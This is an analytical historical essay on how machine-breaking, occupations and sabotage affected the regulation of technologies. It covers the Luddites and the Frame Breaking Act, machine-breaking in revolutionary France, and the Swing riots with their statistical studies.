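# What sabotage and direct action against past technologies did to their regulation

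## What sabotage and direct action are, and how their effect on rules can be judged

Sabotage and direct action are ways of opposing a technology by physically interfering with it. English textile workers smashed machinery in the 1810s, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in 1830. In the 1970s protesters occupied building sites for nuclear power stations. Activists later uprooted genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain and France, and in 2020 arsonists burned mobile-phone masts because they feared 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks. Attacks on data centres and artificial intelligence companies followed in 2025 and 2026. Governments later restricted some of these technologies and protected others with harsher penalties. Historians and sociologists have long disputed how far the attacks caused either result.

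### The terms

Direct action means blocking, occupying or damaging the disputed thing itself instead of asking an authority to act. Opponents of a power station take direct action when they sit down in front of the bulldozers, but not when they sign a petition. Sabotage is deliberate damage to property meant to stop an activity or raise its cost. This purpose distinguishes it from vandalism, and the teaching slides *Environmental Activism* make the same distinction for "ecosabotage". In their account, the saboteur breaks the law out of moral or religious concern, to stop or slow something harmful, whereas the vandal acts from boredom, malice or revenge. Occupation means physically holding a site to prevent work on it, which can cost the owner a great deal even if no machine is damaged.

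Civil disobedience is open, non-violent lawbreaking by people who accept arrest and trial in order to challenge a law or policy. The standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* attributes to the philosopher John Rawls, treats it mainly as a message to the majority. Sabotage often has a more practical aim. People who drive spikes into trees, for example, mainly want to stop the felling, whether or not they persuade anyone. Philosophers now use "uncivil disobedience" for principled lawbreaking that is covert, violent, evasive or offensive, and most sabotage fits that description. But the categories overlap. Activists who pull up a crop in daylight and wait for the police are committing sabotage and, on some accounts, civil disobedience too.

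Those accounts differ over whether damage to property is violence. Many officials and scholars say it is, partly because the liberal tradition treats property as an extension of its owner and partly because they expect people who break things to go on to hurt someone. Others count minor, symbolic damage as non-violent, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cone of a warhead. A third position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gene Sharp and Candice Delmas among others, treats property damage as a category of its own. This is the most useful position for tracing political effects, because it leaves open whether a government reacts differently to a burnt mast and to an injured engineer. The boundary is still blurred, since a fire can kill and a threat can frighten people who suffer no physical harm. Calling a protest "violent" also tends to turn the public against it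 and make the police respond more harshly.

Whether such acts are ever justified is a separate question from whether they worked.

### Four outcomes

The sociologist William Gamson classified the results of protest by whether opponents accepted a group as a legitimate spokesman for its constituents and whether those constituents gained anything. Conflicts over technology need other categories, because a firm can leave without any official decision and a legislature can decide in favor of the technology.

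A restriction is a rule that limits, delays or bans the technology. One kind is a moratorium, a temporary official halt to new permits. A protective law shields the technology, for example by punishing attacks on it more heavily or by keeping its location secret. Legislators often protect a type of facility by listing it as critical infrastructure, the legal category for installations that a state regards as essential.

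Withdrawal happens when a firm or laboratory gives up or moves away although no rule obliges it to. In *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, Biggs and Andrews (2015) report two relevant findings by other researchers. Wal-Mart was less likely to open a proposed store when protesters had already blocked one in a nearby city. Violence at American abortion clinics briefly lowered the abortion rate in the surrounding area, while the rate rose in neighbouring areas. Withdrawal may therefore move an activity to a neighbouring area rather than end it.

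The fourth outcome is a loss of credibility, in which officials, journalists or the public stop listening to the cause's campaigners, even those who had no part in the attack. An attack may change nothing, or it may have several of these outcomes at different times. For example, a parliament might raise the penalties within months and restrict the technology five years later.

### From an act to a rule

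Kolb argues in *Protest and Opportunities* that a correlation between protest and policy is never enough to show that one caused the other, and that anyone who claims an effect must explain the process that produced it. Attacks on technology could plausibly affect its regulation through six processes.

The most direct way sabotage can affect rules is through cost and delay. Damage forces the owner to pay for repairs, guards and insurance, and the project falls behind. The owner then compares the cost of continuing with the cost of stopping. The political scientist Joseph Luders built a model on this comparison, which Turner and De Fazio apply to Northern Ireland in *Vacillators or Resisters?*. He distinguishes disruption costs, which the movement imposes, from concession costs, which the target would bear by giving in. The target accommodates if disruption costs are high and concession costs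 are low, and resists if the reverse is true. If both are high, it vacillates between token concessions, negotiation and repression, and if both are low, it follows local custom. A seed company with many other products can drop one trial cheaply, while a government that has committed its energy supply to reactors cannot drop them without a large loss. The threat of damage alone may be enough. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called eighteenth-century wrecking "collective bargaining by riot", and he quotes a colliery manager who, when asked in 1829, thought that owners in north-east England could not cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines.

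Rising costs can equally send the owner to the government for protection, so this route leads to protective laws as well as to withdrawals.

An attack can also force an issue onto the political agenda. It makes news, ministers have to respond, and a question that had waited for years gets a debate or an inquiry. But this attention doesn't necessarily bring agreement. Doug McAdam and Yang Su, whose work Biggs and Andrews cite, found that large and disruptive demonstrations against the Vietnam War drew more attention in Congress but reduced the votes for peace. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998), a review of the field, reports a related finding by Paul Schumaker that coercive tactics worked better while the conflict stayed between protesters and their target, and worse once the wider public became involved. The publicity that gets a subject discussed may therefore undo what a saboteur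 had gained through pressure.

A third route is fear among elites, when officials concede something moderate because they expect worse if they refuse. A review in Southern Changes quotes the sociologist Herbert Haines as observing that Congress passed four major laws of 1964 and 1965, including the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, in the middle of a racial crisis. According to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, President Kennedy said that boycotts and protests had made his administration act faster, and he feared that without reform Black Americans would turn to the militants. This route works only if officials believe that a concession will calm things down. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments usually take such concessions back once the turmoil is over.

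Kennedy's fear depended on there being moderates to deal with. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines the radical flank effect as the harm or benefit that radical groups bring to the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate ones. Grandy and Hiatt describe a positive effect, in which the contrast makes moderates look reasonable, and a negative one, in which outsiders lump the two together and the moderates share the blame. How moderates respond can matter. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) cite a study of the Texas women's movement in which moderate factions gained a hearing with political elites by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals. With AI, being lumped in with radicals is already a concern for moderates. In an essay on anti-technology extremism (ideologies that justify violence against technology or the people behind it), the Lowy Institute takes care to distinguish the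 campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI from it. Researchers now use experiments to study how large either effect is.

The fifth route is repression. The state responds to an attack with arrests, surveillance and heavier sentences, and some of this becomes permanent law. In a study of 60 protest incidents in the Philippines, Malaysia and Thailand that Giugni summarises, militancy hurt the protesters' chances because it made repression more likely, except where the group was large. Repression can also backfire on the government by winning sympathy for the protesters. On 5 October 1968 police in Derry charged civil rights marchers with batons in front of Irish television cameras. A month later, as Turner and De Fazio found in the minutes of a Downing Street meeting, a British minister told Northern Irish ministers that the coverage had created strong support in Britain for "one man – one vote".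 The marchers had defied a ban but attacked nobody. Sympathy of this kind is harder to win through sabotage at night, which leaves only a wrecked machine to film.

Finally, a trial can become a public hearing on the technology. The defendants admit the act, plead not guilty and argue necessity, meaning that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. If the judge allows this defense, they can call experts and challenge the technology itself. Legal Planet's *Asserting “Climate Necessity” in Defense of Civil Disobedience* traces the strategy to American anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and notes that some climate activists have avoided conviction with it. An acquittal does not change the disputed rule, so any effect on it must come through publicity or through officials who no longer expect juries to convict. Only people who are caught or turn themselves in can use this strategy.

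### Why "the rule changed afterwards" proves little

The things that anger saboteurs usually anger voters, competitors and regulators too. An accident at a plant may lead to both an arson attack and a new safety law, in which case the law would have come without the arson. A confounder is a third factor like this, which could explain the change by itself or explain both the protest and the change. In the case of machine-breaking, one confounder is that many employers also disliked the new machines. Hobsbawm, who thought machine-breaking more effective than most historians allowed, conceded that nobody can determine how much of the delay in adopting the machines was due to the workers and how much to their employers.

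Reverse causation is also possible. People may attack a technology because they sense that it is already losing, or choose places where they expect sympathy. Researchers also introduce bias when they focus on famous cases. Kolb complains that comparative work on nuclear protest kept returning to countries with strong movements, such as France and Germany, and seldom looked at Belgium or Canada, where protest was weak. Without the weak cases, researchers can't tell whether a movement's strength made a difference.

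Systematic studies of whether violence and disruption help protesters have produced contradictory results. Gamson examined 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that those using violence or disruption succeeded more often. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and, according to Giugni's summary, concluded that tactics had no effect and that success depended on broad national crises. In studies of strikes, violence was associated with success in France but with failure in Italy.

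### Four tests

Timing is the first test because it is the easiest to apply. If a council published its draft rule before the first attack, the attack cannot have started the process, though it may have sped it up or made the rule stricter. The second test is to compare places that had attacks with similar places that had none. The third is to check for other possible causes, and the fourth is to check what decision-makers said at the time.

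An invented case shows why one comparison may not be enough. A company plans a new kind of waste plant in 200 towns. Saboteurs attack the sites in 100 of them and leave the other 100 alone. Before the attacks, 20 towns in each group restrict the plants. Two years later, 48 of the attacked towns and 36 of the others restrict them.

Looking only at the attacked towns, the saboteurs can point to 28 new restrictions. But 16 towns without attacks also passed one, so the most that the attacks can claim on this comparison is the difference, 12. Now suppose that some councils were hostile to the plants before anyone attacked them. Among the 80 towns in each group that began without a rule, the results are these:

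| Council before the attacks | Attacked towns: new rules | Other towns: new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile to the plants | 25 of 50 | 10 of 20 |
| Friendly to the plants | 3 of 30 | 6 of 60 |

Whether or not their town was attacked, half of the councils hostile to the technology passed a rule, as did a tenth of the friendly ones. The remaining 12 disappear because the saboteurs had struck more often where the council was already hostile. But the comparison would hide a real effect if councils in the quiet towns acted because they had read about attacks next door.

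Biggs and Andrews made this kind of comparison with real cities, using the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960, in which Black students occupied seats that shops in the American South reserved for white customers. They compared 334 cities, 66 of which had sit-ins between February and mid-April. No city desegregated its counters before May, so these sit-ins came before any desegregation. After accounting for other possible causes, such as the strength of local civil rights organisations, the segregationist vote and the incomes of Black residents, they found that a sit-in raised the odds of desegregation by the end of the year about fivefold. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Sit-ins in nearby cities also raised the odds, a spillover that the comparison of invented towns might not show.

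This is good evidence that an occupation can work, but it transfers poorly to sabotage because the students damaged nothing and the shops depended partly on Black customers. Biggs and Andrews expect less effect where protest is hard to see and the target does not need the protesters' business, and reactors and seed laboratories seldom need it.

Most conflicts over technology also offer far fewer than 334 places to compare, sometimes only one country and one law. Researchers must then rely more on documents, and private ones are better evidence than speeches. William Craig, Northern Ireland's home affairs minister, had justified an earlier ban on marches by the threat of disorder. In November 1968 he banned most marches in Derry for a month. Turner and De Fazio found a letter in which the police force's chief inspector reminded him that the police had not advised it. Craig also kept resisting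 when Luders's cost model predicted that he would waver, which Turner and De Fazio attribute to ideology or emotion.

Politicians have reason to deny that they gave in to violence, and activists have reason to take the credit. A minister's silence about an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack had no influence on a restriction. The cause of a protective law is usually much easier to establish, because a government that raises the penalty for sabotage has good reason to name the sabotage.

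## Luddite machine-breaking and British law, 1811 to 1817

The Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and north of England who broke machinery, mostly in 1811 and 1812, in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Many of their demands were to enforce old rules on wages, training, machinery and the quality of goods, some of which Parliament had repealed two years before the machine-breaking began. "Luddite" has since come to mean anyone hostile to new technology.

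### The old rules

Most of these rules dated from the sixteenth century. A statute of 1563 fixed the length of the working day, required apprenticeships and let magistrates set wages every year, as Horn (2005) explains in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*. A slightly older law barred employers in the woollen trades from hiring anyone who had not served an apprenticeship. The croppers, who raised the nap of woollen cloth and sheared it, looked to the old woollen statutes to keep out the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap. The framework knitters of the Midlands, who made stockings and lace on hand-operated frames, relied on a royal charter from Charles II. They read it as allowing only "full-wrought" stockings, knitted as a tube, and permitting the destruction of frames that made inferior goods.

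Workers had tried petitions and lawsuits for decades. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes how Midland knitters in the 1770s petitioned Parliament and backed a bill to regulate their wages and the use of apprentices. They sacked the houses of Samuel Need, an employer who had given evidence against them, and destroyed some 300 of his frames only after the bill failed. In Wiltshire, opponents of the gig mill prosecuted a clothier in 1795 and lost. An attempt to have the machines declared a legal nuisance also failed in 1802, while other opponents were burning mills there. The cotton weavers of Lancashire gathered a petition with supposedly more than 130,000 signatures, but got only a select committee in 1808. Troops shot dead two weavers at a mass meeting in Manchester, and a strike won a 20 per cent pay rise that soon disappeared.

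Meanwhile, Parliament was dismantling the old rules. It suspended the woollen statutes in 1803, renewed the suspension annually and repealed them in 1809. In 1814 it repealed the apprenticeship clauses of the 1563 statute, and by then magistrates had also lost the power to set wages.

The law mattered more to some frame-breakers than to others. The historian Matthew Roberts, as summarised by Griffin, found that lawsuits and trade unions were central in Nottingham town but not in the surrounding villages, where much of the breaking took place.

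### Three campaigns and what they won

All three outbreaks came during a depression. Britain's economic war with Napoleon had closed the American market, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, so wages fell while food prices rose. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, thinks the depression made every dispute over pay or machinery more dangerous but did not make Luddism inevitable.

The knitting frames in Nottinghamshire were old technology. The knitters objected to low piece rates, untrained labour and "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from flat cloth made on a wide frame. Early in 1811 a group in the village of Arnold disabled some of the offending frames without breaking them and, according to Griffin, left the missing parts in local churches as security for fair prices. The hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work and often owned the frames, refused to compromise. On 11 March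 a crowd broke 50 or 60 frames. Fifteen days later a public meeting of Nottingham hosiers condemned the attacks but also recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings.

That agreement seems to have lasted through the summer. When it collapsed in the autumn, the attacks resumed on a larger scale, and in November the hosiers moved their prices closer to what the workmen wanted. Some makers of black silk stockings added sixpence a pair. The workmen published an address of thanks listing the firms that had signed, and Randall takes the list as a sign that those firms' property would now be safe. On 4 December the hosiers offered to hear further grievances if the disorder stopped. The disorder eased until the knitters saw that many hosiers were ignoring the agreement. Horn estimates that the Midland Luddites carried out at least 100 attacks and destroyed about 1,000 of the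 region's 25,000 frames.

The shearing frame could replace the Yorkshire croppers entirely. From February 1812 they attacked small finishing workshops around Huddersfield, whose owners had often bought the frames reluctantly, to keep up with the large mills. By early April most of these small masters had either taken the machines down or seen them smashed, and they did not try to put them back. The owners of the large mills, who had led the campaign to repeal the woollen statutes, had no intention of giving way. On 9 April a crowd wrecked the machinery in a large mill near Wakefield. Three days later the manufacturer William Cartwright and a guard of soldiers beat off an attack on his mill at Rawfolds, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. At the end of the month gunmen killed another mill-owner, William Horsfall. After that the Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for weapons.

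The difference between small and large owners fits Luders's cost model. A small master lost little by giving up one machine he had never much wanted, while Cartwright had staked his business on machinery.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, machine-breakers attacked power looms, and the attacks overlapped with food riots and radical politics. On 20 April 1812, defenders of Daniel Burton's weaving factory at Middleton fatally shot five people. The crowd came back the next day and destroyed Burton's house. Some days later the firm announced that it would stop working its looms, reportedly because its insurers would not cover the losses. On 24 April, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms. Randall nevertheless judges that the weavers won no concession on the use of power looms.

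### The Frame Breaking Act

Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, asked the Commons on 14 February 1812 to make frame-breaking punishable by death. According to Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, he said that nearly 1,000 frames had been broken around Nottingham and that the existing penalty, fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, had deterred nobody. Parliament had set that penalty in 1788 in response to earlier frame-breaking. Ryder also admitted that the disturbances had "altogether subsided" for more than a week, but he wanted the new law in case they returned. He based his case on the danger to the state, saying that neither the frequency of the crime nor the difficulty of catching offenders would by itself justify hanging.

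Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* became law on 20 March. Its preamble gives the "Outrages" as the reason for the Act, so sabotage clearly led to protective law in this case. The Act made it punishable by death to deliberately destroy stocking or lace frames, the goods on them, or mill machinery that prepared wool or cotton for those trades. Because villagers were keeping silent, a second clause required anyone with another person's frame in the house to report damage to the owner within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48, or face a fine and prison. This applied to most knitters, who rented their frames. The Act was to expire on 1 March 1814.

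Critics of the bill doubted that it would work. Lord Byron attacked it in his first speech in the Lords. Hansard records Earl Grosvenor predicting that it would only make "the artful more artful", and the Earl of Carlisle complaining that ministers should first have tried a companion bill for local watch patrols. The most telling objection came from George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk and a supporter of repression, who warned Ryder that his informers would stop helping if their evidence could hang a man.

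Coldham was largely right about prosecutions. At the Nottingham assizes in March the judges had to use the law of 1788, because the offences on trial were older than the Act. They transported five men, two for fourteen years and three for seven, and the other defendants went free. Randall calls the Act ineffectual as a tool of prosecution, but he thinks that it and the soldiers who arrived at the same time changed the mood in the East Midlands. Nobody can separate the Act's effect from that of the soldiers. Comparing other regions is of little help, because the Act's wording did not cover shearing frames or power looms.

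Hansard's report *Frame Breakers' Bill* shows that the government returned to the subject in December 1813. One member objected that the disturbances behind the first law had ceased. That month, before the law expired, Parliament replaced it with a new Act that punished frame-breaking with transportation for life. Smaller waves of breaking followed in 1814 and from the summer of 1816 into early 1817, and in July 1817 Parliament passed another temporary Act, to run until August 1820. Ministers had presented the first law as an emergency measure, but it and its successors were together due to run for more than eight years.

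### Soldiers and hangings

Troop figures vary because historians count different things. Ryder told the Commons that 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry had gone to Nottingham between mid-November and 9 December 1811, which he called the largest force ever needed against a local disturbance. For the whole campaign, Hobsbawm gives 12,000 and notes that this was more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. For the spring of 1812, Randall counts about 7,000 men around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire, or roughly 13,000 in all. He excludes the local militia, perhaps 12,000 in Yorkshire and about as many in Lancashire and Cheshire. Robert Reid, whom Randall cites, put the total at around 35,000.

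The army also changed its methods. General Thomas Maitland, who commanded in the north, kept his troops together instead of scattering them among threatened mills, marched them through Manchester to impress the town, and recruited spies. Magistrates arrested suspects in large numbers and questioned them harshly. Randall thinks the questioning probably included torture. The government meant to destroy the movement, whereas earlier governments had often let riots end on their own.

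Special judges tried the Yorkshire Luddites at York in January 1813. The Frame Breaking Act did not cover cloth-finishing machinery, so prosecutors had to use other laws, including the law against murder. Mass hangings followed, and historians generally date the end of the Luddite threat from that month. Horn puts the number of Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813 at more than thirty.

### The framework knitters' bill

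While the soldiers were arriving, the Nottingham knitters went back to Parliament. Their leader, Gravenor Henson, publicly criticised machine-breaking, though many officials suspected that he was Ned Ludd. In April 1812, his committee collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a bill against "frauds and abuses" in the trade. The bill would have banned certain cheap goods and regulated how hosiers paid their workers.

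In July a Commons select committee heard the hosiers' objections. Luddite Bicentenary (2012), a website that retells the events day by day from documents of the time, summarises the evidence of John Parker of Nottingham. Parker conceded that the bill would probably not affect his business, but he opposed any constraint on any business and objected even to the trouble of drawing up a list of prices. The Commons passed the bill in a much weakened form.

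The Lords rejected the Framework-knitters Bill in one afternoon, on 24 July. The debate, reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012), was short and one-sided. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that employers would dismiss workers in slack times rather than pay them a minimum wage, and that Parliament should not ban cheap goods that people wanted to buy. Lord Liverpool, the Prime Minister, recommended "laisser faire" and credited Britain's commercial superiority to its machinery. Lord Holland blamed meddling legislation for ruined industries he had seen abroad. Viscount Sidmouth, who had succeeded Ryder as Home Secretary, said he trusted in God that nobody would propose such a principle again.

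Randall thinks the violence helped the hosiers against the bill. In April two men had shot and wounded William Trentham, a hosier accused of cutting women's wages, and in June Coldham was still writing to the Home Office about employers' fear of assassination. The violence may have influenced the Commons, where the bill lost most of its force. In the Lords debate, none of the four speakers mentioned frame-breaking, and all but Lauderdale praised the good intentions behind the bill. Peers who wanted to reject it had good reason to bring up the violence, so their silence is some evidence that it did not influence them.

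Lauderdale's record supports this. He moved the rejection of the knitters' bill in July, but Hansard shows that in March he had entered a formal protest against hanging frame-breakers. Since he thought that punishment too harsh, he is unlikely to have opposed regulation in order to punish the Luddites. Henson had identified the real opposition when he wrote that the knitters had only "Dr Smith's Disciples" to contend with, meaning the followers of the free-market economist Adam Smith.

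### Was Parliament already committed?

The Luddites could not have caused the repeal of the woollen statutes, which came two years before the first frame was broken in Arnold. The Wiltshire attacks of 1802 are a more likely cause, since Parliament suspended the statutes the year after, and they may have led it to consider repeal sooner. But large manufacturers were lobbying hard for repeal in any case, and Randall credits the result to their campaign.

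The repeal of 1814 did come after the Luddites, and their violence could have hastened it. Horn, drawing on Randall's earlier research, holds that after Luddism the state increasingly identified its interests with those of the large innovating manufacturers and applied free-market ideas more systematically. This is plausible, but it would mean only that Parliament moved faster in a direction it had already chosen. The knitters' experience supports that reading, because Parliament refused to regulate their trade with or without violence. Their bill of the 1770s failed before they attacked Need's frames, and their bill of 1812 failed after a year of attacks. The attacks brought harsher penalties and more soldiers, and at most a somewhat earlier end to rules that Parliament was already removing.

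### The historians' dispute

Hobsbawm argued that machine-breaking sometimes succeeded, and he traced the belief that it never did to the quick defeat of the Luddites. He distinguished attacks that put pressure on an employer from attacks on a machine that threatened jobs, and he thought the first kind more effective. Events in Nottinghamshire in 1811 support him. Hosiers twice offered better prices within weeks of an outbreak, while falling demand was pushing wages down, so the state of trade can't explain the offers. Hobsbawm also quoted an 1814 letter in which the Nottingham town clerk conceded that destroying frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce firms that rented them out.

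Hobsbawm's best examples of bargaining by riot predate the Luddites. Northumberland miners won a sizeable wage rise after the riots of the 1740s. When West Country weavers rioted in 1726 and 1727, the government in London scolded the employers for provoking them, and Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. Hobsbawm contrasts that attitude with the Home Office's from the 1790s onwards. Bargaining by riot worked best when the state was willing to stand aside or mediate, which it no longer was by 1812.

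In *The Luddites* (1970), Malcolm Thomis was sceptical of larger claims about the movement. According to Randall, Thomis saw machine-breaking as a calculated policy with little connection to revolutionary politics, and as something workers resorted to where trade unions were weak or absent. The first point fits Nottinghamshire, where the breakers chose their targets by the prices a hosier paid and usually left other frames alone. The second is harder to accept, because the concessions of November 1811 required people who could negotiate a price list as well as people who could threaten, and Randall finds it hard to believe that these were separate groups. The communities that signed Henson's petition in their thousands had also spent the winter refusing to inform on anyone.

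E. P. Thompson placed Luddism at the point when Parliament abandoned laws that had protected workers and imposed free-market principles on them against their will. He also saw something close to insurrection in parts of the movement. Randall agrees with Thompson about custom and law. He says eighteenth-century riots had often worked as a rough dialogue, in which a crowd stated its grievances, a magistrate put pressure on the employers and the two sides settled, but that by 1812 the employers and the government had stopped taking part.

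This explains better than the rival accounts why the Nottingham concessions didn't last. Each agreement depended on every hosier keeping to it, and those who did had to compete with others who went on paying less. Employers could also withdraw their concessions on prices when trade was bad or the danger had passed. Only Parliament could have bound all the hosiers by law and made the gains permanent. Depression might have broken the agreements anyway. Randall says they failed partly because of it and partly because local authorities would not press the hosiers into a regulated system.

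Some attacks delayed machinery for much longer. Horn reports that an attack in Leicester in 1787 seems to have kept mechanised spinning out of the town for a generation, and that after the Wiltshire attacks of 1799 to 1802 the gig mill did not return there until after 1815. These local cases count against the economic historians David Landes and Joel Mokyr, who deny that workers' resistance slowed mechanisation at all. The Wiltshire case is less clear, because Yorkshire was already overtaking the West Country in woollens and a declining region has less reason to invest.

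### Machine-breaking in revolutionary France

Horn's comparison with France suggests what machine-breaking could do when the authorities felt less secure. The largest French outbreak came in 1789, as part of the Revolution. On 14 July, the day the Bastille fell, several hundred woollen workers forced their way past royal troops into the manufacturing suburb of Rouen and destroyed English-style spinning machines. By autumn, crowds around the city had wrecked more than 700 spinning jennies, nearly all that manufacturers and officials had bought or built on the English model in the previous few years.

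Local authorities punished some rioters as examples, hanging several, but many also gave in to the rioters' opposition to machines. In Troyes, a textile city in Champagne, a crowd killed the mayor on 9 September 1789 after placards had accused him of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although this put at least 800 people out of work. Manufacturers there quietly dropped their plans to buy modern spinning machines and moved into hand-woven cloth. When they petitioned the National Assembly for money in 1791, they explained that rioters often attacked such machines. In 1792 officials in Amiens endorsed a proposal to end public funding for workshops that depended on new machinery.

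Jacques Sauvade had spent six years setting up a mechanised metal workshop in Saint-Étienne when a crowd burned it down in September 1789, even though he had already promised to suspend the project and had handed essential parts to the mayor. Two years later he had received only 1,500 livres in compensation for an investment of 5,000, and he moved his fork-making business to another region. Horn compares him with James Hargreaves, the English inventor of the spinning jenny. After crowds destroyed his machines in the 1760s, Hargreaves moved to Nottinghamshire, which was notorious for machine-breaking. Horn's explanation is that English manufacturers could rely on the state to protect them, while French ones feared that the next riot might become a revolution.

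Horn says his account of English manufacturers' thinking is provisional, and other historians of France disagree with him about the effect of the attacks. Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel concluded that workers' hostility was no serious obstacle to machinery in France, since the authorities severely punished the outbreaks of 1790 and 1791 and compensated the owners. The Revolution also brought war and economic collapse, either of which would have discouraged investment. Horn himself blames war, smuggling and shortages of raw materials and skilled labour for the slow progress after 1799, when manufacturers again believed the workforce was under control. These other causes can explain much of the national delay, but they cannot easily explain the ban in Troyes, which the city's rulers imposed within a day of the riot to prevent another.

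## The Swing riots of 1830 and the reforms that followed

The Swing riots were an uprising of English farm labourers that began in Kent in August 1830, peaked in November and died out the following spring. Labourers destroyed threshing machines, burned barns and haystacks, and demanded higher wages. The riots were named after "Captain Swing", a fictitious figure like Ned Ludd, whose signature appeared on many of the threatening letters sent to farmers and clergymen. Historians have listed about 3,000 incidents, enough for economists to test statistically what caused the riots and how they affected politics.

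### Riots, bargains and trials

Labourers threshed grain in winter, separating it from the husk by hand with a flail. Before the machines came, this work supplied up to half of their winter income. The threshing machine, which the Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle invented in 1786, spread slowly at first, then faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. Labourers also faced poor harvests in 1828 and 1829, and employers had replaced yearly hirings with contracts as short as a week. Enclosure, the division of common land among private owners, had left many villagers with nothing but their wages. The parishes, which supported the poor from a local tax called the poor rate, had become less generous.

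Crowds of 200 to 400 went from farm to farm, while arsonists worked at night. A witness at a Wiltshire trial testified to hearing more than 100 people say that they would break every threshing machine in the county and have two shillings a day (testimony reprinted by the Tasmanian family historian Byers). Rioters attacked 514 machines in the second half of 1830 alone, according to *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2019).

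Some local authorities made concessions. On 24 November 1830 magistrates in Norfolk, who were responsible for keeping order, issued a notice blaming the disturbances mainly on threshing machines and low pay. They recommended that farmers stop using the machines and pay able-bodied men ten shillings a week. They also promised to enforce the law against rioters, but expected to need no severe measures if landowners provided work. The Peel Web's *The Swing Riots in Norfolk, 1830* reproduces the notice, which was not binding and so did not restrict the use of the machines.

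The Whig government that took office the same month was less accommodating. Its Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, blamed magistrates for being too lenient, and a special commission of three judges tried rioters in five southern counties. Across the country, nearly 2,000 people stood trial. Judges sentenced 252 of them to death, of whom 19 were hanged. Another 481 went to penal colonies in Australia and 644 to prison. Only one person, a rioter, is known to have died in the riots themselves.

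### Did the machines cause the riots?

To find out where the machines were, Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, from 466 parishes, that either offered a farm with a machine or listed a manufacturer's customers. They added the machines mentioned in official farming surveys and compared the result with a list of riots that local historians had compiled from court records and newspapers. Between 1830 and 1832, 26.1 per cent of parishes with at least one known machine had a riot, compared with 13.6 per cent of parishes with no known machine.

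This comparison could be misleading. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Some other local condition may also have encouraged both machines and riots. Most of the machines were also missing from the advertisements. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had an advertisement that mentioned one.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that influences the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. If the outcome varies with the instrument, the suspected cause must be responsible. Their instrument was the share of heavy clay soil in each parish. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and wheat was hard to grow on English clay, so farmers on heavy soil bought fewer machines. The risk of a riot could affect a farmer's decision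 to buy a machine, but it could not affect the soil.

The estimate comes from dividing the difference in riots between parishes by the difference in machines. After allowing for population, region and other differences, Caprettini and Voth found that a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If the difference in machines explains the whole difference in riots, each recorded machine accounts for about 6.5 riots (0.214 ÷ 0.033).

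Without the instrument, the estimate is only about 0.35 additional riots per machine. Part of the gap probably arises because each recorded machine stands for several that no newspaper mentioned, so 6.5 is too high for a single real machine. The method also assumes that soil affected unrest only through threshing machines. Heavy soil had no relation to spending on poor relief or to riots before 1830, which supports this assumption. But wheat districts may still have differed in some way that mattered only in the crisis of 1830, and no test can fully rule that out.

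Machines led to less unrest where labourers had other ways to support themselves. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because they had to make these comparisons without the instrumental variable.

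These findings about the causes of the riots also affect how to study their consequences. Riots were more common in wheat-growing parishes far from factories, where voters might have behaved differently even if there had been no riots.

### The election of 1831

In 1830 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Nearly deserted places sent members to Parliament, while Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had none of their own. The Whigs, under Earl Grey, proposed to give seats to the industrial cities and votes to more property owners, and most Tories opposed them. In March 1831 their bill passed its first major vote in the Commons by one vote. Grey then asked the King to dissolve Parliament, and the election that followed was in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs won, and the bill became the Great Reform Act in June 1832.

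Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots had helped the Whigs win. Across the 244 English constituencies, they compared the number of riots within 10 kilometres with the share of seats won by reformers (Whigs and a few Radicals). They controlled for each constituency's vote in 1826, its members' votes on an earlier reform proposal, the power of local patrons, and the local population and economy. Each additional riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share.

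A constituency with 12 riots nearby would be in the top quarter, and one with a single riot nearby would be in the bottom quarter. At 0.47 percentage points per riot, the difference of 11 riots corresponds to a difference of 5.2 points in reformers' share of seats. Most constituencies elected two members, so reformers would win about one more seat in ten constituencies like the first than in ten like the second.

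Between the elections of 1830 and 1831, the reformers' average share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this increase to the riots. By their figures, however, the riots raised the share by 5.2 points, to 48.1 per cent, which is 38 per cent of the increase.

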